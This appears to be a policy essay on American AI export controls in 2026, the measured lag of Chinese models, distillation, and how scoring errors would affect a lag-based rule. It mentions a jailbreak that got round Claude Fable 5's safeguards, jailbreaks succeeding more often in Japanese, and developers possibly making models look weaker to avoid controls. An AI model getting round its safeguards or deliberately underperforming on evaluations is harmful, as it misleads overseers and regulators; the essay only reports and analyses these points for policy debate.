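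Selling such a chip to China requires a licence. BIS used to refuse applications by default, but in January 2026 it began to judge those for chips at about the H200's level case by case. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster.

The newest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It deals with a gap that TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes: a Chinese company that could not legally buy an advanced chip could still rent time on one in another country. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists the main changes:

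- Suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips for data centres that give "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau, in China or in another country under an American arms embargo. A company also counts if its ultimate parent is based there.
- Exports of these chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a licence, because BIS sees a risk that buyers there will pass them on. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.
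- BIS presumes that advanced chips from designers it has not approved belong in category 3A090.a, and manufacturers now have fewer ways to rebut this.

BIS (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, and that it brings remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments. These provisions do not refer to how good Chinese models are.

The one rule that would have covered models in general did not use a capability score either. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule, which created a new control category, 4E091, for the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Ten thousand H200s would take about four months to do that many at full speed, and longer in practice. The rule left out models with public weights, and *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticizes this gap for putting most open-weight development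 outside the controls. BIS rescinded the rule in May 2025. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* noted that the Trump administration had promised a replacement without saying what it would contain.

Training computation is only a rough measure of a model's ability, though it is easier to count. OpenAI's o3 scored far above GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. A developer that trains a model on a stronger model's answers can also get similar ability with much less computation.

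One current policy uses a capability score. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, Executive Order 14409 (2 June 2026) instructs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. Developers can then ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for review. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) adds that the review lasts up to 30 days and that the order rules out mandatory licensing.

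| Rule | What it measures | Capability score? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip categories | Speed and density of the chip | No |
| November 2026 rule | The chip, where it goes, and who uses the computing power | No |
| Diffusion rule (rescinded) | Operations used in training, and whether the weights are public | No |
| Executive Order 14409 | Hacking ability on a classified test | Yes, but taking part is officially voluntary |

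### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Ten days after the executive order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. This was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). Commerce probably used an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately, without the usual period for public comment.

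The legal basis depends on what counts as the export. Rozenshtein considers three possibilities. Model weights fit the law best, but they never leave Anthropic's servers, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees. Dangerous answers, such as working attack code, arguably count as controlled technology. Ordinary remote use of a model probably does not, which is why the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend the law to remote access. An essay in the Harvard Law Review also finds that the existing rules fit poorly, since BIS has said that being able to access information does not by itself count as a release of it.

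No published score triggered the order. The dispute was over a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards, that a tester had found in Fable 5. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. Anthropic said the jailbreak had turned up a handful of minor vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find.

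That disagreement is partly about measurement. Withdrawing Fable 5 would have protected very little if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, which someone could have checked by giving both models the same tasks, tools and number of attempts. An English-only test could still have missed much of the risk in either model. In Japan's part of the joint safety exercise, jailbreaks of one model succeeded more than twice as often in Japanese as in English.

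The government lifted the controls nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to further safeguards. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold*, argues that the order was hard to sustain while comparable capabilities were available elsewhere. The order still affected other developers. On 26 June, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration allowed a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, calls the result licensing in all but name. Saif Khan, a former adviser in the Biden administration, called it an "almost vibes-based system", according to the news site PYMNTS.

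Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, returned to the subject in October. In *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (2026), he points out that the government still had not published its framework, so outsiders did not know which models it covered. They can't tell how large an error in the hacking benchmark would change whether a model is covered.

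### The lag in political argument

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail are much more prominent in speeches, letters and news coverage than in the export-control rules. Over about a month in summer 2026, people in Washington used figures ranging from weeks to nine months.

| Who and when | Lag | What the figure supported |
|---|---|---|
| Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic, 15 July | Six to nine months | Tighter export controls |
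| Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, 22 July | "From months to weeks" | A rethink of American AI policy |
| Representative Ro Khanna, 13 August | Possibly three to six months | More testing of Chinese models for propaganda |

*US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth and Chow, 2026) reports that Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, called the figure "kind of an average if you look at models" at the Aspen Security Forum. The figure is closer to CAISI's estimates of six and eight months than to Epoch AI's four. Anthropic has a commercial interest in restricting Chinese developers because it competes with them, though that doesn't make the figure wrong. At the time, Congress was preparing bills to further restrict China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment.

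Chow's claim of "weeks" came a few days after Moonshot AI and Alibaba announced new models. Kimi K3 trailed by less than two months on one index, which gives the claim some support, but it was well behind the best American models at hacking in joint British and American tests published the next day. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Chow: "I don’t think anybody truly knows what’s going on".

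In a letter to the Commerce Department for the Democrats on the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Khanna (2026) also used the joint evaluation of Kimi K3, but for its findings on the model's safeguards. Khanna complains that CAISI no longer publishes its results on manipulated content. A statement from the committee's Democrats cites reports that the White House removed two CAISI leaders and that CAISI was unable to publish some model assessments. If officials withhold assessments, the public debate will rely more on developers' own figures.

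The lag has also been an argument against domestic regulation. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), President Trump delayed an earlier version of the June order because it might threaten America's lead over China.

### Opposite conclusions from the same gap

A small gap between US and Chinese models can suggest that export controls have failed. According to Chow, some experts put the US lead at three years or more when the United States first restricted chip sales in October 2022. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but says DeepSeek still produced highly competitive models, partly through more efficient algorithms. Alvin Graylin, a technology specialist, told DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) that the curbs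 had forced Chinese developers to be more creative and efficient. A commentary in Lawfare goes further, calling it a fallacy that denying technology to rivals keeps the United States ahead.

Chhabra draws the opposite conclusion, that if the lead is only six to nine months and Chinese developers are closing it by copying, the United States should tighten controls before the lead disappears. The lawmakers behind the new bills seem to reason similarly.

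People also disagree about what a large gap would mean. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, says Chinese developers may lag by up to nine months and names export controls among the pressures on them, which suggests that controls are working and should stay. But someone could also argue that a comfortable lead makes it safe to sell more. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made a version of this argument about chips, rather than models, on CNBC in July 2025, when he defended selling China a chip he ranked as only America's fourth best. Two months later, he used CAISI's first DeepSeek evaluation to declare that American AI "dominates".

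All four conclusions can be reasonable because the gap alone does not show what the controls have done. That would require a comparison:

effect of controls = lag with controls − lag without controls

Suppose the measured lag is four months. The controls caused the whole lag if Chinese models would otherwise have caught up completely, and none of it if they would have trailed by four months anyway. Evaluators can measure the actual lag, but nobody can observe what it would have been without controls, so even a perfect measurement would not settle whether controls work.

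Better measurement could still narrow the disagreement. The estimates for 2025 and 2026 differ partly because evaluators use different tests. Someone who thinks controls have failed can cite Kimi K3's lag of 1.2 to 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, while someone who thinks they are working can cite CAISI's estimate of eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Distillation and the narrow gap

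Distillation could also explain a narrow gap. If Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, they could stay close behind without being able to reach the same level on their own. Developers everywhere distil their own models, but Anthropic and OpenAI complain that Chinese companies use false accounts to distil theirs.

SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, from an American think tank, describes how this works. A developer sends questions through a "transfer station", an intermediary that hides where they come from. The American model answers, the answers come back through the intermediary, and the developer uses them as training text. Anthropic attributes the following numbers of exchanges with Claude to four companies:

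| Company | Exchanges |
|---|---|
| Alibaba | 28.8 million |
| MiniMax | 13 million |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 |

These are Anthropic's allegations and minimum counts, and they cover different periods. Beijing rejects the accusations as baseless. Companies with higher counts don't always have more capable models. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 came close to the best American models on some indexes, had about an eighth as many exchanges as Alibaba, and Z.ai, which made the strongest open-weight model for hacking in CAISI's September assessment, is not on the list. But a model could learn more from a few well-chosen answers than from many ordinary ones, and Moonshot AI may have collected more since.

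Chhabra estimated that without distillation the United States could have been "a year to 18 months ahead". With a current lead of six to nine months, that would mean distillation has shortened the gap by between 3 months (12 − 9) and 12 months (18 − 6). Even 3 months is several times the plausible effect of testing DeepSeek V4 Pro in Chinese instead of English. But Seth and Chow's report gives no method for the estimate, which depends on how good the Chinese models would have been with their own data alone.

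Giulia Neaher of the Stimson Center, another think tank, attributed much of Kimi K3's success to talent, infrastructure and resources. She told DW that distillation can work like teaching pupils to pass tests, which raises their scores but may not improve their learning. SCSP acknowledges in its report that Chinese engineers have made real gains and that benchmark results cannot separate these gains from the effects of distillation.

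The policy response depends on what a model gains from distillation. If distillation transfers real ability, the benchmark scores are accurate and a Chinese model is as useful, or as dangerous, as its scores suggest, but its developer might fall behind after losing access to American models. The obvious policy is then to close the accounts used for distillation. If distillation mostly transfers a style of answering that suits public tests, the scores are too high, the true lag is already longer than it appears, and evaluators first need better tests.

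Account closures could provide a rough test of whether distillation has been holding the gap down. Chhabra said in July that Anthropic was shutting down millions of accounts a week that helped distillation. If distillation was holding the gap down, the lag should grow for Chinese models trained after the closures. The results so far are mixed. By December the gap on the Artificial Analysis index had widened sharply, but AISI matched Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, to an American model only four months older. A widening could also have other causes, including faster progress in the United States or a shortage of chips in China.

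It is easy to read too much into a trend in the gap between American and Chinese models. In SCSP's approximate reading of Epoch's index, the American lead fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, then rose to 9 by November 2025. Someone who extrapolated from only the first two dates would have expected China to take the lead within a few months.

### A rule that triggers at six months

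No American rule depends on the lag. But suppose Congress told BIS to tighten chip controls whenever the lag fell below six months. If an evaluator estimated the lag at eight months, BIS would not tighten them. The table shows when that would be a mistake.

| Size of the error | If the estimate is too long | If the estimate is too short |
|---|---|---|
| One month | True lag 7 months: no change | True lag 9 months: no change |
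| Two months | True lag 6 months: no change, but with no margin left | True lag 10 months: no change |
| Four months | True lag 4 months: the rule should have triggered | True lag 12 months: no change |

A measurement error changes the decision only if the estimated lag and the true lag are on opposite sides of the threshold. The rule triggers when the lag is below six months. With an estimate of eight months, evaluators can ignore every fault that makes Chinese models look too good, because the true lag would be even longer. If the estimate had been five months, the rule would trigger and those faults would matter. An error of one month would be enough to change the decision, because a true lag of six months is not below the threshold.

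When errors are random, one can estimate the chance of a mistake. If the errors follow a bell curve and nothing else is known about the lag, an estimate of eight months with a standard error of one month leaves a 2% chance that the true lag is below six months. That chance rises to 16% with a standard error of two months and 31% with a standard error of four.

Whether officials should act on a 31% chance depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If failing to tighten controls in time would do four times as much harm as tightening them needlessly, it is worth acting on any chance above 20%. With an estimate of eight months, officials should then tighten controls if the standard error is four months but not if it is two. If the two mistakes would do equal harm, they should wait until the chance passes 50%, which cannot happen with an estimate of eight months under these assumptions.

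#### Applying the rule to the published estimates

CAISI estimated DeepSeek V4 Pro's lag at eight months, which would not have triggered the rule. Language plausibly affects the estimate by half a month to a month, too little to change that result. A different choice of tests would have triggered the rule, since DeepSeek's own results imply a lag of about two months.

GLM-5.2 is a much closer case. CAISI put it six months behind, exactly at the threshold, so an error of half a month would decide the outcome. Language alone could cause an error that large. So could leaving out the prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, which would have made the lag look longer. Epoch's average of four months for open-weight models would have triggered the rule by a clear margin. In practice, then, Congress's choice of evaluator would decide most cases.

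#### Repeated testing

A rule that triggers when the estimated lag falls below six months would also trigger by chance if evaluators applied it often enough. Suppose the true lag stays at eight months, each estimate has a standard error of two months, and evaluators make four independent estimates a year. Each estimate has a 16% chance of falling below six months, so there is about a 50% chance that at least one does in a given year. Requiring two estimates in a row below six months would reduce the chance of a false trigger to about 7%.

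If BIS waited for a second estimate, it would respond to a real narrowing about three months late. Waiting also would not reduce bias, since estimates from the same tests share the same faults. Two evaluators with different tests, such as CAISI and Epoch, would be a better check than one evaluator testing twice.

### Which direction of error matters more

Testing a model only in English can miss abilities that appear in another language. That makes a Chinese model look weaker and the lag look longer, so the six-month rule might fail to trigger when it should. A poor prompt or a faulty hosting service has the same effect. The benchmarks that developers report tend to make the lag look shorter, since a company is likely to publish the tests on which its model does well. The rule might then trigger when it should not.

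On present evidence, the inflation from chosen benchmarks is much larger than the effect of hidden ability. It could amount to several months for V4 Pro, though some of that difference comes from tests whose inclusion in the suite is debatable. It is also easier to correct, because an outside evaluator can run other tests on any model with public weights. Hidden ability is harder to notice, because an evaluator who never tries Chinese prompts sees nothing unusual in the English results. Most of the evidence that its effect is small comes from models weaker than today's best.

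The two mistakes also differ in how easily BIS can reverse them. If it licenses a large shipment of chips because the lag looked long, it can't get the chips back, but if it refuses a sale because the lag looked short, it can approve the sale later, just as it restored access to Fable 5 within three weeks. This is a reason to worry more about hidden abilities than their likely size would suggest. But refusals can also have lasting effects, because Chinese buyers may switch to domestic chips and not come back.

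A formal rule would also change developers' incentives. Chinese developers now have good reason to advertise strong results, but if a narrow lag brought tighter controls, they would gain from looking weaker. They could publish fewer scores or delay releasing models, since the lag counts only released models. American developers that benefit from controls might instead stress the benchmarks on which Chinese models do well. Kaplan raised a similar problem with limits based on perplexity, which developers could get around by making their own models' scores worse.

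### The argument that scoring errors hardly matter

The best argument against worrying about measurement error is that export controls act on computing power. A licensing officer looks up the chip's performance, the buyer and the destination, and would make the same decision whether Chinese models were two months behind or twelve. In *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks*, Sherman (2026) argues from the history of export controls that they tend to work better on physical goods than on software and data. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights, so controls have to work at an earlier chokepoint.

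A benchmark score measures how well one copy of a model does on a set of tasks, but chips determine how many copies a country can run. Suppose the best Chinese and American models were equally capable, and China had enough chips to run 100,000 copies while the United States could run a million. The capability lag between the two countries would be zero, yet American companies could do ten times as much work with AI, including AI research. Export controls could therefore be having a large effect that the lag doesn't measure.

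This is mostly right about individual licences but less convincing about the rules the officer applies, because someone has to choose the thresholds and decide when to change them. The performance figure of 4,800 was a policy choice, and in January 2026 BIS opened the way for chips with more than three times that figure. Anyone who defends or attacks such a change has to say what Chinese developers could do with the chips, and the measured capabilities of Chinese models are part of the evidence. Just Security accepts that controls impose costs and delays but doubts that they can still determine who leads in AI, a claim that can't be judged without measuring who is leading.

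Supporters who argue that the main benefit of export controls is that China can run fewer copies of a model would also need to stop treating a long lag as proof that the controls work. A count of chips or computing power would be better evidence of that benefit than CAISI's eight-month lag estimate or Epoch's four-month one.

The argument hardly applies to controls on the models themselves. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* traces how export controls spread from chips to chipmaking equipment, then to remote computing, and in 2026 to Anthropic's models. A restriction on a model rests on a judgement about what that model can do that others can't. Under Executive Order 14409, a benchmark is supposed to inform that judgement, and an error that moved a model across the threshold would change whether the government reviewed it before release. The benchmark is classified, so outsiders cannot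 check which languages, prompts or tools the agencies use.
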